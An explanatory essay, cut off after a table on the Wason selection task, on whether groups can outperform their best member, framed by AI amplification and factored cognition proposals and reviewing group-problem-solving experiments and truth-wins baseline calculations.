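# Can people working together solve problems that none of them could solve alone?

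## What would it mean for a group to exceed its best member?

Research on group problem solving compares what people achieve together with what they, or people like them, achieve alone. Psychologists have made such comparisons for most of a century, using puzzles, survival exercises, course examinations and brainstorming tasks, and scholars in economics, sociology and management have studied the question too. Their findings conflict, in part because the tasks differ, and a group that does well at algebra may do badly at inventing slogans. Much of the remaining conflict arises because the standards of comparison differ. A group can do better than its average member, better than its best member, or better than its members could ever have done separately, and writers often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

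The difference matters for a family of proposals about supervising AI systems. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed *amplification*, in which a person answers questions beyond his own ability by delegating sub-questions to many assistants, or to copies of himself, and assembling their replies. A closely related idea, *factored cognition*, is to solve a problem by splitting it into self-contained parts and giving each part to someone who need not know the whole. Andreas Stuhlmüller founded the non-profit Ought to study it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from the questions that one person with a computer can answer in 15 minutes. Such a person can look up facts and do calculations, but probably cannot learn enough about an unfamiliar field of physics to say anything useful. Ought wanted to know whether many small contributions, from people who do not see the big picture, could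 add up to the answer to a difficult problem. The approach rests on the premise that many people, each with limited time and ability, can exceed any one of them if someone organises the work well.

### Better than whom?

The claim that groups do better than individuals can mean three things. The weakest version is that a group beats its average member. A group that picked one member at random to do all the work would match that average over many tries, so any skill at telling good answers from bad ones should help it do better. The second version, that a group beats its best member, is harder to achieve. The others have to recognise who the best member is, or at least recognise the right answers when they hear them, and then add something that member lacked. The strongest version is that a group solves problems that no member could solve alone, even with unlimited time.

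The words "however long" matter because a group can outdo its members just by having more time. Teams build large software systems and individuals don't, because the work takes more hours than one working life holds. Time matters for the unfamiliar physics question too. A thousand people who each spend 15 minutes on it separately will all fail, while one bright person with several free years might well learn the field and answer it. So none of the thousand could solve the problem alone in 15 minutes, but at least one of them could probably solve it eventually. If good organisation turned those thousand quarter-hours into an answer, it would have replaced one person's time. That would be valuable, and it may be all a hurried supervisor needs. But success under a time limit would not show that organisation can also make up for ability that no member has, however long they work.

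To test any of these claims, a researcher needs to know what the people would have done without one another. An *interacting group* is a set of people who work on a problem together and can exchange information. A *nominal group* is the same number of people working alone for the same number of hours, whose results the researcher combines afterwards as a baseline. Because the two differ only in whether their members exchange information, comparing them separates the effect of interaction from the advantage of numbers. *The Task Space*, a 2026 comparison of groups and individuals on 20 kinds of task, drew its nominal groups at random from a pool of people who had done the same task alone. It used two measures that earlier work had distinguished. An interacting group has a *weak group advantage* if it does better than a randomly chosen member of a comparable nominal group, and a *strong group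 advantage* if it does better than the best member of that nominal group.

Other researchers compare groups with their own members. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) asked 146 students in Romania to imagine that they had survived a plane crash in the far north of Canada and to rank 12 objects by their importance for survival. The students ranked the objects alone, then in 48 groups of about three, with various instructions about how to reach a decision. The researchers scored each ranking by its distance from an expert's. On average, the groups did 0.2 points worse than the mean of their own members and 5.5 points worse than their best member.

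Most of the 5.5-point gap was there before anyone spoke, because the average member of a typical group was already 5.3 points from the best one. Discussion left the groups slightly worse than their average member, so they failed to exceed even that member, let alone their best.

A group can be compared with its own best member or with the best of an equal number of people working separately, known as a nominal group. Comparing a group with its own members answers the question most people have in mind, which is whether, say, three people did better together than the ablest of them did alone. It also means that every member attempts the task before the group does. Seeing the problem a second time should help the group, but its members have already committed themselves to answers, which may not help. Comparing the group with a nominal group avoids both effects because nobody has to do the task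 twice. However, the two conditions then contain different people, so the experimenter has to recruit enough of them, and assign them at random, for the differences to cancel out.

### The truth-wins baseline

Some problems have an answer that everybody accepts on hearing it. A group should solve such a problem whenever at least one member could have solved it alone. In 1955, Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon gave a formula for how often that should happen.

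Let *p* be the chance that a person drawn at random solves the problem alone. That person fails with chance 1 − *p*. If *n* people work independently, the chance that every one of them fails is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. In all other cases somebody succeeds, so the expected success rate is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one person in five can solve a problem, the chance that all four members of a group would fail alone is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. The chance that at least one would succeed is therefore 0.59. This is called the *truth-wins baseline* because it assumes that a group solves the problem whenever at least one member can.

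Suppose that real groups of four solved this problem half the time. They would have more than doubled an individual's success rate, but done worse than four people working separately, provided that somebody could collect the four answers and recognize a correct one. In a 1972 theory of group productivity, the psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term *process loss* for the gap between what members' abilities would allow and what the group achieves. Here the process loss is 0.09. Many groups show both a large weak advantage and a process loss in the same experiment.

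How far a group can beat the baseline depends on how hard the problem is. If half of all individuals can solve it, the formula gives six people a success rate of 0.98, which no group could noticeably improve on. If only one individual in twenty can solve it, the rate for six people is 0.26, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Experiments with easy problems therefore provide very little evidence about the boldest claim.

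The formula also applies to one person working for longer. Suppose that a person has a chance *p* of solving a problem in an hour, and that each further hour is an independent attempt. The chance of success within *n* hours is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so four people working separately for an hour each are as likely to succeed as one person working for four hours. In practice, somebody who fixes on a wrong idea in the first hour is often still stuck on it in the fourth, and four separate people would then do better. The single person does better when they can build on what they learned in earlier hours. The physics question is an extreme case of learning. Nobody can answer it in a quarter of an hour, so *p* for an attempt of that length is zero, and the formula gives zero for any number of people working separately. A group could succeed only if later contributors built on what earlier ones had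 found out, which is what Ought hoped to arrange.

Researchers can easily set this baseline too high, which makes groups look worse than they are. The formula assumes that members succeed or fail independently of one another, but people with the same training tend to know and miss the same things. It also assumes a single problem. If half the problems on a test have a *p* of 0.4 and nobody can solve the other half, the average *p* is 0.2, and putting that average into the formula for groups of four gives 0.59. Applying the formula to each problem separately gives 0.87 for the solvable half and zero for the rest, or 0.44 overall. Groups that solved every problem any of their members could solve would therefore appear to suffer a process loss of about 15 percentage points.

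If groups reliably exceed a properly calculated baseline, then some of them must have solved problems that none of their members would have solved alone in the same time. Some groups can also do this when the overall success rate is at or below the truth-wins baseline. Suppose that 59 groups out of 100 contain a member who could solve the problem alone. In 12 of those groups, the others talk that member out of the right answer. In 5 of the remaining 41 groups, the members work out together what none of them would have found alone. The total is 52 successes, so the experimenter reports a process loss of 7, even though 5 groups exceeded their best member. To identify those 5 groups, the experimenter has to know what each member could do before working with the group.

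### Luck and the best scorer

An organisation that wants to rely on one able person instead of a group has to choose that person before the work starts, usually based on past performance. Experimenters mostly identify the best member afterwards, by checking who scored highest on the same task the group did. The two methods can lead to different choices, because the highest score on any one occasion is partly luck.

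The size of this effect is easy to calculate in the simplest case, where three people of equal ability take a test and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. The average distance between two such scores is 2/√π, or 1.13 standard deviations. Three scores make three pairs, and the three distances always add up to twice the gap between the highest and lowest scores. That gap therefore averages 3 × 1.13 ÷ 2, or 1.69 standard deviations. By symmetry, the highest score is on average half of this above the mean, or 0.85 standard deviations. This shortcut doesn't work for six people, but numerical integration gives 1.27.

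The three people were equally able. Yet if they now worked as a group and did as well as each of them does on a typical day, the group would fall 0.85 standard deviations short of its "best member", the person who happened to score highest. With six people it would fall 1.27 short, because the highest of six scores reflects more luck, on average, than the highest of three.

In practice, the top scorer's lead comes partly from ability and partly from chance. If half of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people and half from chance, the top scorer will on average keep half of that lead on a second test of the same kind.

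An experiment with students in Hamburg illustrates how much this can matter. In Schmucker and Häseler's *To Be or not to Be Part of a Team*, 108 undergraduates answered ten multiple-choice questions on their course, each with five options, first alone and then again in pairs. Individuals averaged 2.96 correct answers and pairs averaged 3.78. The higher-scoring partner in each pair had averaged 3.83 alone. The abstract describes the teams as marginally ahead of the better partner, but the averages in the results put them marginally behind. On its face, working with a partner did not help the abler student, even with the extra time of a second round.

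But if all 108 students had known equally much and all ten questions had been equally hard, chance alone would have spread the individual scores with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The higher of two such scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 3.8 correct answers, almost exactly what the better partners scored. Although the students surely differed in what they knew, a good part of the better partner's lead was probably luck, so a teacher who replaced each pair with its stronger member could not have counted on a score of 3.83.

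A simple remedy is to identify the best member on one set of problems and compare that person with the group on another. The usual definition of strong group advantage doesn't do this, because it picks the best individual in the nominal group by performance on the same task. Whether that is unfair to the group depends on whether anyone can check the answers. If someone can, an organiser could collect six separate attempts and keep the best, even if it was partly luck, so a group that can't beat the best of six isn't worth using. But when nobody can check the answers, the organiser can't tell which of the six is best, and no real alternative to the group could match a best member picked afterwards.

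### What a total score conceals

Luck makes groups look worse than they are, but tests with many questions tend to make them look better when the aim is to find out whether a group solved something that its members could not. For example, three people taking a ten-question test might know different parts of the material.

| | Questions they can answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
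| Ben | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6 |
| Carla | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 10 | 6 |
| All three together | 1 to 10 | 10 |

Suppose a group scores ten on a test and its best member scores six. The group does far better by total score, but each question could be answered by at least one member working alone. The members only had to listen to whoever knew the answer, so the group did not solve any question that was beyond all of them individually.

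For every question except 7 and 10, two of the three people know the answer. If the three voted, and the one who did not know guessed, they would get at least eight right without exchanging reasons. A score of eight is two more than the best member's but two less than the truth-wins baseline of ten, so it includes a process loss. It is not evidence that the group solved something beyond all its members.

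Test length affects the two biases differently. Chance averages out over many questions. For someone who gets about 70 per cent right, it moves the score by some 14 percentage points on a test of ten questions and by fewer than 5 on a test of a hundred. So a longer test reduces the top scorer's luck, but it does not reduce the gaps in one member's knowledge that another can fill. We should therefore expect groups to beat their best member's total almost routinely on a long examination over a broad syllabus.

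### The dispute over the classroom teams

Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black reported in 1989 that 215 of 222 student teams (97 per cent) had a higher total test score than their best member. Michaelsen taught at the University of Oklahoma, where he, Watson and others had developed a way of teaching large classes in permanent teams. *Team Learning*, by Michaelsen, Watson and colleagues, recommended the method to business schools struggling with rising enrolments. Students took each test alone and then immediately retook it with their team, and both scores counted towards the course grade.

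This figure was startling in a field used to finding process losses. The three researchers attributed it to their teams' experience of working together, on tasks that mattered to them, for real rewards. Laboratory groups typically consist of strangers working on problems that don't matter to them. The result later appeared in *Getting Started with Team Learning*, a guide for instructors, which gives the proportion as 98 per cent and attributes it to the trust that builds up in a lasting team, whose members become willing to challenge one another and to risk being wrong.

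Beyond the high score, the researchers claimed to have demonstrated an *assembly bonus effect*, a term Barry Collins and Harold Guetzkow introduced in 1964. Propp's *In Search of the Assembly Bonus Effect* describes it as a better outcome than a combination of the members' individual efforts could account for. Beating the best member is not enough to show this effect. Anna, Ben and Carla beat their best member by four, but a combination of their individual efforts accounts for the whole gain.

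Tindale and Larson (1992), in *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?*, made that objection. They argued that teams should be assessed question by question. The nominal group gets credit for each question that any member answered correctly, and its total is the truth-wins baseline for judging the real team. Using computer simulations based on the 1989 findings and some of their own data from similar classes, they concluded that an assembly bonus was highly unlikely. The teams did not reach the truth-wins baseline. They thought the classroom teams had performed much like ordinary laboratory groups.

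A rough calculation shows how easily a figure like 97 per cent can arise. Suppose that each of a team's six members has an independent 70 per cent chance of getting each of 100 four-option questions right. The highest scorer will get about 76. If the team simply gives its members' most common answer, without discussion and drawing lots to break ties, it will score about 94, assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. The truth-wins baseline, which counts every question that at least one member had right, is above 99. Such a team would beat its best member in practically every class studied, while still losing five or six questions that at least one member had right. Real questions differ in difficulty, and students tend to miss the same hard ones, so the true gap would be narrower. But the team comes out far ahead in this calculation without any contribution from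 trust, experience or real rewards.

Michaelsen and Watson, now writing with Albert Schwartzkopf as well as Black, rejected all of it. They replied that Tindale and Larson had misapplied the simulation, that the new data were too limited to rely on, and that the claims about how well ad hoc laboratory groups perform were inflated. Tindale and Larson restated their position, and the exchange ended there.

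The complaint about the small amount of new data may well be fair, and a simulation can go wrong in many ways, but neither point supports the original inference. The 1989 comparison was between a team's total score and its best member's. With or without a simulation, that comparison can't distinguish a team that pools what its members know from one that works out what none of them knew. The criticism of that inference doesn't undermine the finding that these teams did better than their top students had done alone. If the purpose is to get the most marks on a broad examination, it hardly matters whether they did so by insight or by pooling.

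Three years later Stasson and Bradshaw (1995), in *Explanations of Individual-Group Performance Differences*, found the same split within one study. Their groups beat their best member on the total score, but on single questions they often did worse than the member who did best. Their main explanation, also given in the table above, was that members have complementary areas of knowledge and make up for each other's weaknesses. They also allowed for "synergistic" effects of working in a group. Propp describes the opposing, reductionist view that a group can do no better than the sum of its parts.

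An answer sheet can help decide between them. The relevant questions are those that every member missed alone and the team then got right. But a team whose members all don't know the answers will still get a quarter of its four-option questions right by guessing, and a second look at a question sometimes helps a person working alone. Only successes beyond what guessing and a second look would produce would count as something the group had added.

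## Do small groups beat the best individual when the answer can be checked?

A group is most likely to beat its best member on problems where anyone can check a proposed answer. If one member finds the solution, the others will accept it, and until then they can catch one another's mistakes. One line of experiments on such problems starts with a 1932 study by Marjorie Shaw, who gave three well-known puzzles to students in a social psychology class. More than twenty years later, social scientists still cited the study as evidence that groups are better than individuals at solving problems.

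### Shaw's puzzles

In the first puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives have to cross a river in a boat that holds three. Only the husbands can row, and no husband will let his wife be with another man unless he is there too. In the second, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross in a boat that holds two. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries, and only one of the cannibals can row. The third puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of three discs to another position, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

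Half of the class, 21 students, worked alone, and the other half formed five single-sex groups of four. Everybody attempted the puzzles in the same order. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) used Shaw's counts to calculate the truth-wins baseline for each puzzle with the formula given earlier.

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Truth-wins baseline |
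|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

Shaw combined the results from the three puzzles. Her groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts (53 per cent) and her individuals in 5 of 63 (8 per cent), and she credited the difference to the interaction between members. Lorge and Solomon replied that a group of four has four chances of including someone who can solve the puzzle. On that basis alone, two or three of the five groups should have solved the first puzzle and one or two the third. Three groups solved the first and two solved the third, which is well within the range of chance.

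The result for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle is harder to explain with the formula. No individual solved the puzzle, so the formula gives a baseline of zero, but three groups solved it. Lorge and Solomon calculated that a gap this large would have a probability of about 3 per cent if the baseline model were true, and they rejected the model for this puzzle.

The 21 failures don't prove that nobody could have solved it. If one student in ten could, a sample of 21 would contain no solver about 11 per cent of the time, and at least three of five groups would contain one about 23 per cent of the time. Both would happen only 2 or 3 per cent of the time, so the result is still surprising, but it rests on three successful groups. Those groups had also just practised on another river-crossing puzzle, and Lorge and Solomon thought that groups might learn more than individuals from one puzzle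 to the next. Two groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none, so Shaw's 15 group attempts provide much less information than attempts by 15 separate groups would have.

The small number of groups also weakens the critics' argument. With a baseline of 46 per cent, at least four of the five groups would solve the first puzzle about 14 per cent of the time by chance, so only a perfect record would have looked unusual. Shaw's experiment was therefore unlikely to detect a moderate advantage over the baseline.

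*Group Problem Solving* (Marquart, 1955) repeated Shaw's comparison but judged the real groups against nominal ones, and the real groups were no longer clearly superior. Shaw's results therefore still support a weak group advantage, since her groups did far better than a typical individual. The evidence for a strong group advantage is limited to one puzzle and five groups.

### Half a solution each

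As a second explanation for Shaw's results, Lorge and Solomon suggested that the puzzles had two stages. In the jealous husbands puzzle, the solver first has to realise that the boat should carry just a husband and his wife, although it holds three. The remaining crossings are fairly repetitive. If one member can manage only the first stage and another only the second, they can solve the puzzle together although neither could alone.

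Suppose that 15 per cent of students can do both stages, 15 per cent only the first, 15 per cent only the second, and 55 per cent neither. About 48 per cent of random groups of four will contain somebody who can solve the whole puzzle. Another 13 per cent will contain nobody who can do both stages, but will have one member who can do the first and another who can do the second. In total, 61 per cent of groups would have the skills to solve the puzzle, very close to the three in five that succeeded.

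The close fit is weak evidence for the model, because Lorge and Solomon chose the percentages to reproduce Shaw's result. They meant the model to make groups look less impressive, since it attributes a group's success entirely to its members' abilities. But if the model were right, about one in five successes would have come from a group in which no member could have solved the puzzle alone.

Shaw's record of mistakes is compatible with this. On the jealous husbands problem, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, and none of the five groups did. If each group made the right first move whenever at least one of its members would have made it alone, there would be about a 45 per cent chance of all five groups getting it right. Shaw's groups may have caught errors through discussion, but the figures can be explained without it.

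Lorge and Solomon also proposed a test. An experimenter could take people who fail the first stage, give them its solution, and count how many can finish the puzzle. The experimenter could then use that count and the number who get through the first stage alone to predict how often groups should succeed by pooling, instead of guessing the percentages.

### When one correct member is enough

These calculations assume that a group accepts a right answer as soon as one member has it. Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, spent much of his career studying when this happens. He called the process *truth wins*.

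Sometimes one correct member isn't enough. In Laughlin's work on vocabulary and verbal analogies, a lone member with the right answer often failed to persuade the others, and groups generally needed two. In the earlier example, where one person in five can solve the problem, 59 per cent of groups of four contain at least one solver, but only 18 per cent contain two or more.

Laughlin explained the contrast by *demonstrability*, the degree to which someone with the right answer can show the others that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, gave four conditions for it:

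1. The members agree on a system of ideas for solving the problem, such as arithmetic or the rules of a language.
2. They have enough information to reach a solution within that system.
3. Members who haven't solved the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when somebody proposes it.
4. The member who has solved it has the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate the solution to the others.

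Mathematics problems usually meet all four conditions, and Laughlin and Ellis found that groups working on them behaved much as the truth-wins model predicts. A single equation with two unknowns fails the second condition, however well everybody knows algebra. Vocabulary questions often fail the third, because a person who doesn't know a word has little reason to believe one colleague's definition over another's. *The more the merrier*, a study of group size, uses this third condition to define a highly demonstrable problem as one whose correct solution is likely to be recognised even by people who failed to solve it.

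The fourth condition can fail even when the mathematics is easy. Nate Meikle, a business professor at the University of Kansas who has revisited the idea for teams in organisations, points out that people in a meeting have conflicting motives. He told Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, that he might want the right answer but want even more to please his boss. Laboratory groups of students have no boss to please, so their results probably overstate how well the groups most people work in perform.

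Even perfect demonstrability only lifts a group to the truth-wins baseline. To exceed it, the members have to improve on one another's work.

For a long time, Laughlin's own groups did not beat the best individual. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems in which they had to infer a rule. The groups were about as good as the second-best individual at proposing correct rules, and as good as the best at avoiding implausible ones. Demonstrability may explain the difference, because a single counterexample can show that a rule is wrong, whereas other rules may also fit the examples that support a correct one.

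### The letters-to-numbers problem

The task on which groups finally did better was a code-breaking puzzle. The experimenter assigns the digits 0 to 9 at random to the letters A to J, which can be done in about 3.6 million ways. The solvers try to discover the code in as few trials as possible. Each trial has four steps:

1. The solvers propose a sum in letters, such as A + B.
2. The experimenter gives the answer, also in letters.
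3. The solvers propose a hypothesis about one letter, such as A = 1.
4. The experimenter says whether the hypothesis is true.

In the version that Wiley and Jensen used, solvers could then propose a complete code or go on to the next trial. A group goes through the same steps as an individual, except that its members have to agree on each equation and hypothesis. It therefore gets no more evidence per trial than one person does.

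Much depends on which equation the solvers choose. Suppose that the code is this:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

A solver who asks for A + B receives the answer D, because A stands for 3, B for 5 and D for 8. The answer would also be D if the letters stood for 1 + 2 = 3 or 4 + 2 = 6. There are 32 such possibilities, and no letter has the same value in all of them. The best guess is that A stands for 1, which is true in 7 of the 32 cases but false in this one.

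If the two digits had added up to ten or more, the answer would have had two letters, and the solver would have known that the first was 1, because two different digits can't add up to more than 17. Even so, a two-letter sum hardly ever identifies more than one letter.

A solver who adds all ten letters does better. The digits from 0 to 9 add to 45, so the two letters in the answer must stand for 4 and 5. Adding the other eight letters gives 36, which identifies the letters for 3 and 6, and the solver can continue in the same way.

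| Trial | Letters added | Sum | Answer in letters | What the solver learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten | 45 | GB | G = 4, B = 5 |
| 2 | The remaining eight | 36 | AJ | A = 3, J = 6 |
| 3 | The remaining six | 27 | IH | I = 2, H = 7 |
| 4 | The remaining four | 18 | ED | E = 1, D = 8 |

Only C and F are left, and they must be 0 and 9. The solver uses the hypothesis in the fourth trial to ask whether C = 0, and the answer determines both values. These four additions work for every possible code, so anyone who knows the method can finish in four trials without luck or help.

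The task meets Laughlin and Ellis's conditions almost perfectly. Everybody knows arithmetic, a few equations are enough to determine the code, and a member who notices that the ten digits add up to 45 can convince the others in a few seconds.

### Three people against the best of three

The first clear success came in Laughlin, Bonner and Miner (2002), *Groups perform better than the best individuals on Letters-to-Numbers problems*. Such a strong group advantage is unusual. *The environment matters*, a comparison of individuals and pairs, cites the paper as one of the very few studies in which groups outperformed their best members.

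Four years later, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) studied how many people a group needs. In this second paper under the same title, individuals and groups of two, three, four and five each solved two letters-to-numbers problems. Jarrett (2006), in *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*, reports that 760 students took part and describes 40 comparisons between people working alone and groups of each size. These figures are consistent, since 40 groups of each size would need 560 students, leaving 200 to work alone, enough for 40 nominal groups of five.

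Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals, and they proposed more complex equations. Pairs did no better than the better of two individuals. Adding a fourth or fifth member to a group made no detectable difference. Since the best of five people is on average better than the best of three, the groups' lead over the best individual probably shrank as group size increased.

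The groups beat the best of three, four or five students from the same pool, but nobody tested a group against the best code-breaker in the university. Fischetti's *Better Than Individuals*, in *Scientific American Mind*, therefore goes too far in saying that such groups would probably outdo people working separately "even if those soloists are the brightest available".

Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found the same pattern with 90 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago. Thirty worked alone, thirty in pairs and thirty in groups of three, and none of the groups consisted of friends. Everyone faced the same code and had at most ten trials. Wiley and Jensen counted a failure as 11 trials, and they formed nominal groups from individuals who had taken part one after another.

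| | Average trials to solution |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 9.67 |
| Best of two individuals | 8.87 |
| Pairs | 8.87 |
| Best of three individuals | 8.5 |
| Groups of three | 6.7 |

The groups of three beat the best of three individuals by 1.8 trials, a difference that chance alone would produce about once in a hundred experiments. This was a demanding standard, because the experimenters picked the best individual afterwards. The groups' members were not unusually able. At the end of the session, 47 per cent of them solved a short algebra problem, compared with 57 per cent of those who had worked alone.

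There were only ten groups of three, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But the result agrees with Laughlin's larger experiments, and together they are good evidence that groups of three beat the best of three individuals at this task.

Wiley and Jensen also asked whether groups benefit from mixed ability. They counted students who had solved the algebra problem as skilled in mathematics. Pairs with one skilled member did no better than pairs with none, but groups of three did well with only one skilled member. They concluded that a third person helps a group use skills that only one member has.

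That conclusion rests on very few groups. Four groups of three had exactly one skilled member and one had none, while only two pairs had two skilled members. Among students working alone, the skilled ones did not do significantly better than the others. If solving the train problem is such a weak predictor of how well a person breaks the code, it is hard to be confident that the successful groups owed their success to the member who had solved it.

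An earlier experiment by Wiley and Jolly, which Wiley and Jensen summarise, tested pairs on creative problems where prior knowledge tends to fix people on an unpromising idea. Mixed pairs, with one knowledgeable and one less knowledgeable member, did better than the members' individual success rates predicted, while pairs of two less knowledgeable people did worse. The less knowledgeable member of a mixed pair may have helped by not sharing their partner's fixation.

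Wiley and Jensen suspect that groups of three succeed where pairs fail because a third person makes it more likely that somebody will resist a suggestion and make the others justify it. In another of Wiley's studies, pairs of students often passively accepted each other's statements. The explanation is plausible, but Wiley and Jensen had not yet analysed their recordings of the discussions when they published.

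### What the groups did better

Better memory probably doesn't explain the groups' advantage. Wiley and Jensen's participants wrote down every equation, hypothesis and reply, so individuals could consult the same kind of record as groups could.

Solvers working alone made more careless mistakes than those working together. Some solvers proposed an equation whose answer they already knew, for example asking for F − B after learning that A + B = F. Sixty per cent of individuals did this at least once, compared with 53 per cent of pairs and 20 per cent of groups of three. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance.

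Repeating themselves less explains only part of the groups' three-trial lead over the average individual. The 30 individuals repeated themselves 34 times, or 1.1 times each, and the ten groups of three did so 4 times, or 0.4 times each. If every repetition wasted a whole trial, this difference would account for about 0.7 trials of the lead. But a repetition doesn't waste the whole trial, because the solver can still test a new hypothesis.

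Most of the gain must therefore come from choosing equations and hypotheses that reveal more. Wiley and Jensen worked out how many letters each solver could have identified from the replies. Groups of three could have identified 1.64 letters per trial, and the best of three individuals 1.18. The groups' equations averaged 2.4 letters and the individuals' 2.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Laughlin's groups, by contrast, did use more complex equations than individuals. In Chicago, the advantage seems to have come more from which letters the groups combined, given what they already knew, than from how many.

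One way to make sense of this is to extend Lorge and Solomon's idea to a problem with many stages. Suppose that a person has a chance *p*₁ of getting through the first stage, *p*₂ of getting through the second, and so on up to stage *s*. If a group of *n* gets through a stage whenever at least one member does, its chance of solving the whole problem is

P = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)ⁿ] × [1 − (1 − *p*₂)ⁿ] × … × [1 − (1 − *p*ₛ)ⁿ]

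If a problem has ten stages and a person has a 74 per cent chance of completing each one, that person will solve it only 5 per cent of the time. If four such people work separately, the chance that at least one solves it is 18 per cent. If they pool their efforts at every stage, they will solve it more than 95 per cent of the time.

Lorge and Solomon used almost the same figures to argue that such a large advantage was implausible for Shaw's puzzles, because the puzzles would need about ten stages to produce it. But a letters-to-numbers problem takes most solvers between six and ten trials, and each trial is a new chance to choose well or badly. A group can take its second equation from one member and its fifth from another, and so make a better series of choices than any member would have made alone. Anna, Ben and Carla beat their best member's score on the ten-question test in the same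 way, but here the group combines its members' choices within a single problem.

This works only if the members can recognise a good suggestion at each stage, as well as a correct answer at the end. Here they can use arithmetic to do that. It is harder in the river-crossing puzzles, because anyone can check that a move is legal, but a legal move may lead to a dead end several crossings later.

### A method that one person can learn

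If the gain comes from choosing better equations, people should be able to keep it after they leave the group. Laughlin, Carey and Kerr (2008), in *Group-to-Individual Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested this by giving sets of three people four letters-to-numbers problems in a row. Some sets worked as a group on all four problems, some worked individually on all four, and others started as a group and split up after the first, second or third problem.

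People who had solved one problem in a group did better on their own afterwards than people who had always worked alone. On the second and third problems, they did as well as people still working in groups. On the fourth, they did worse than people in groups, because the groups that had stayed together throughout did exceptionally well.

So each former member could do alone most of what the group could do after one problem. Each could apply what the group had worked out, whether it was to add more letters or to think harder before choosing them. The fourth problem suggests that groups kept some of their advantage, or that they went on improving for longer.

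In a further experiment, researchers told both individuals and groups of three which strategy to use. Performance was best when they were told to add all ten letters, as the worked example would suggest. But the groups generally still needed fewer trials than the best of three individuals. A good method therefore doesn't remove the groups' advantage, perhaps because people still have to draw the right conclusions from the replies.

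### Fewer trials or greater reach?

The letters-to-numbers experiments show that a group can beat the best of an equal number of individuals, but not that it can solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone. With enough trials, anyone who can keep a list could break the code by ignoring the equations and testing one hypothesis after another. That would take at most 45 guesses, with up to 9 for the first letter, 8 for the second, and so on.

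When trials are limited, a less efficient solver can run out of them before breaking the code. In Chicago, the thirty people who worked alone were compared in ten sets of three, and the worst in each set averaged 10.6 trials, with failures counted as 11. For ten scores to average that much, at least six must be 11, so at least six of the thirty people ran out of trials. Some groups very likely broke the code within ten trials although no member would have done so alone. But to succeed alone, the members needed only more trials, or a method that they could have learned in a few minutes.

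The number of trials is also only one measure of efficiency. Each trial in a group of three occupies three people, who each think of a hypothesis and then have to agree on one. At 6.7 trials, the group spends about 20 person-trials on a problem that an average individual solves or abandons in fewer than 10. An employer who pays by the hour might prefer the individual, while a laboratory where each trial is an expensive experiment would prefer the group, which learns more from each result.

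In the many-stage calculation, as in the simpler formula, more time can replace more people, provided that one person can make four independent attempts at each stage and tell when one has worked. For a group to solve problems that its members couldn't solve alone, individuals would have to fail at some stage because they lacked knowledge or ability that no number of further attempts would supply. Lorge and Solomon's students with half a solution each would be in that position if those who couldn't see the first stage never came to see it. Neither Shaw nor Laughlin tested for this, because Shaw's students worked on each puzzle only once before going on to the next, and Laughlin chose a puzzle that patience alone can solve. Jarrett quotes the call by Laughlin's team for further research on whether three people are necessary and sufficient on other kinds of problem.

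## Can discussion reach an answer that no member had at the start?

Patience alone can break a letters-to-numbers code, so a better test of whether groups can go beyond their members is a problem that most people get wrong despite knowing all they need to solve it. The psychologist Peter Wason devised one in 1966, called the selection task, which only about one person in ten solves alone. If every member of a group starts with a wrong answer and the group ends with the right one, someone must have found it during the discussion.

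### The four cards

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

| Card | Could the hidden side break the rule? |
|---|---|
| E | Yes, if it is an odd number |
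| K | No, because the rule doesn't cover consonants |
| 4 | No, because a vowel would obey the rule and a consonant may have any number |
| 7 | Yes, if it is a vowel |

The correct choice is E and 7. Many people choose E and 4, apparently because the rule mentions vowels and even numbers. There are 16 possible combinations of cards, so someone choosing at random would be right 6 per cent of the time. People working alone do little better.

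Yet the answer is easy to defend. Anyone who doubts that the 7 matters just has to imagine an A on the back of it. The task therefore meets Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability.

### Moshman and Geil's groups

In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to students working alone and to students in groups of about five. Some of the group members had already tried it alone. About 9 per cent of individuals solved it. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) gives success rates of 10 to 20 per cent for individuals and 70 to 80 per cent for groups.

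That small disagreement about individuals matters a great deal, because the truth-wins baseline rises steeply with the individual rate.

| Chance that one person succeeds alone | Truth-wins baseline for a group of five |
|---|---|
| 9% | 38% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 67% |
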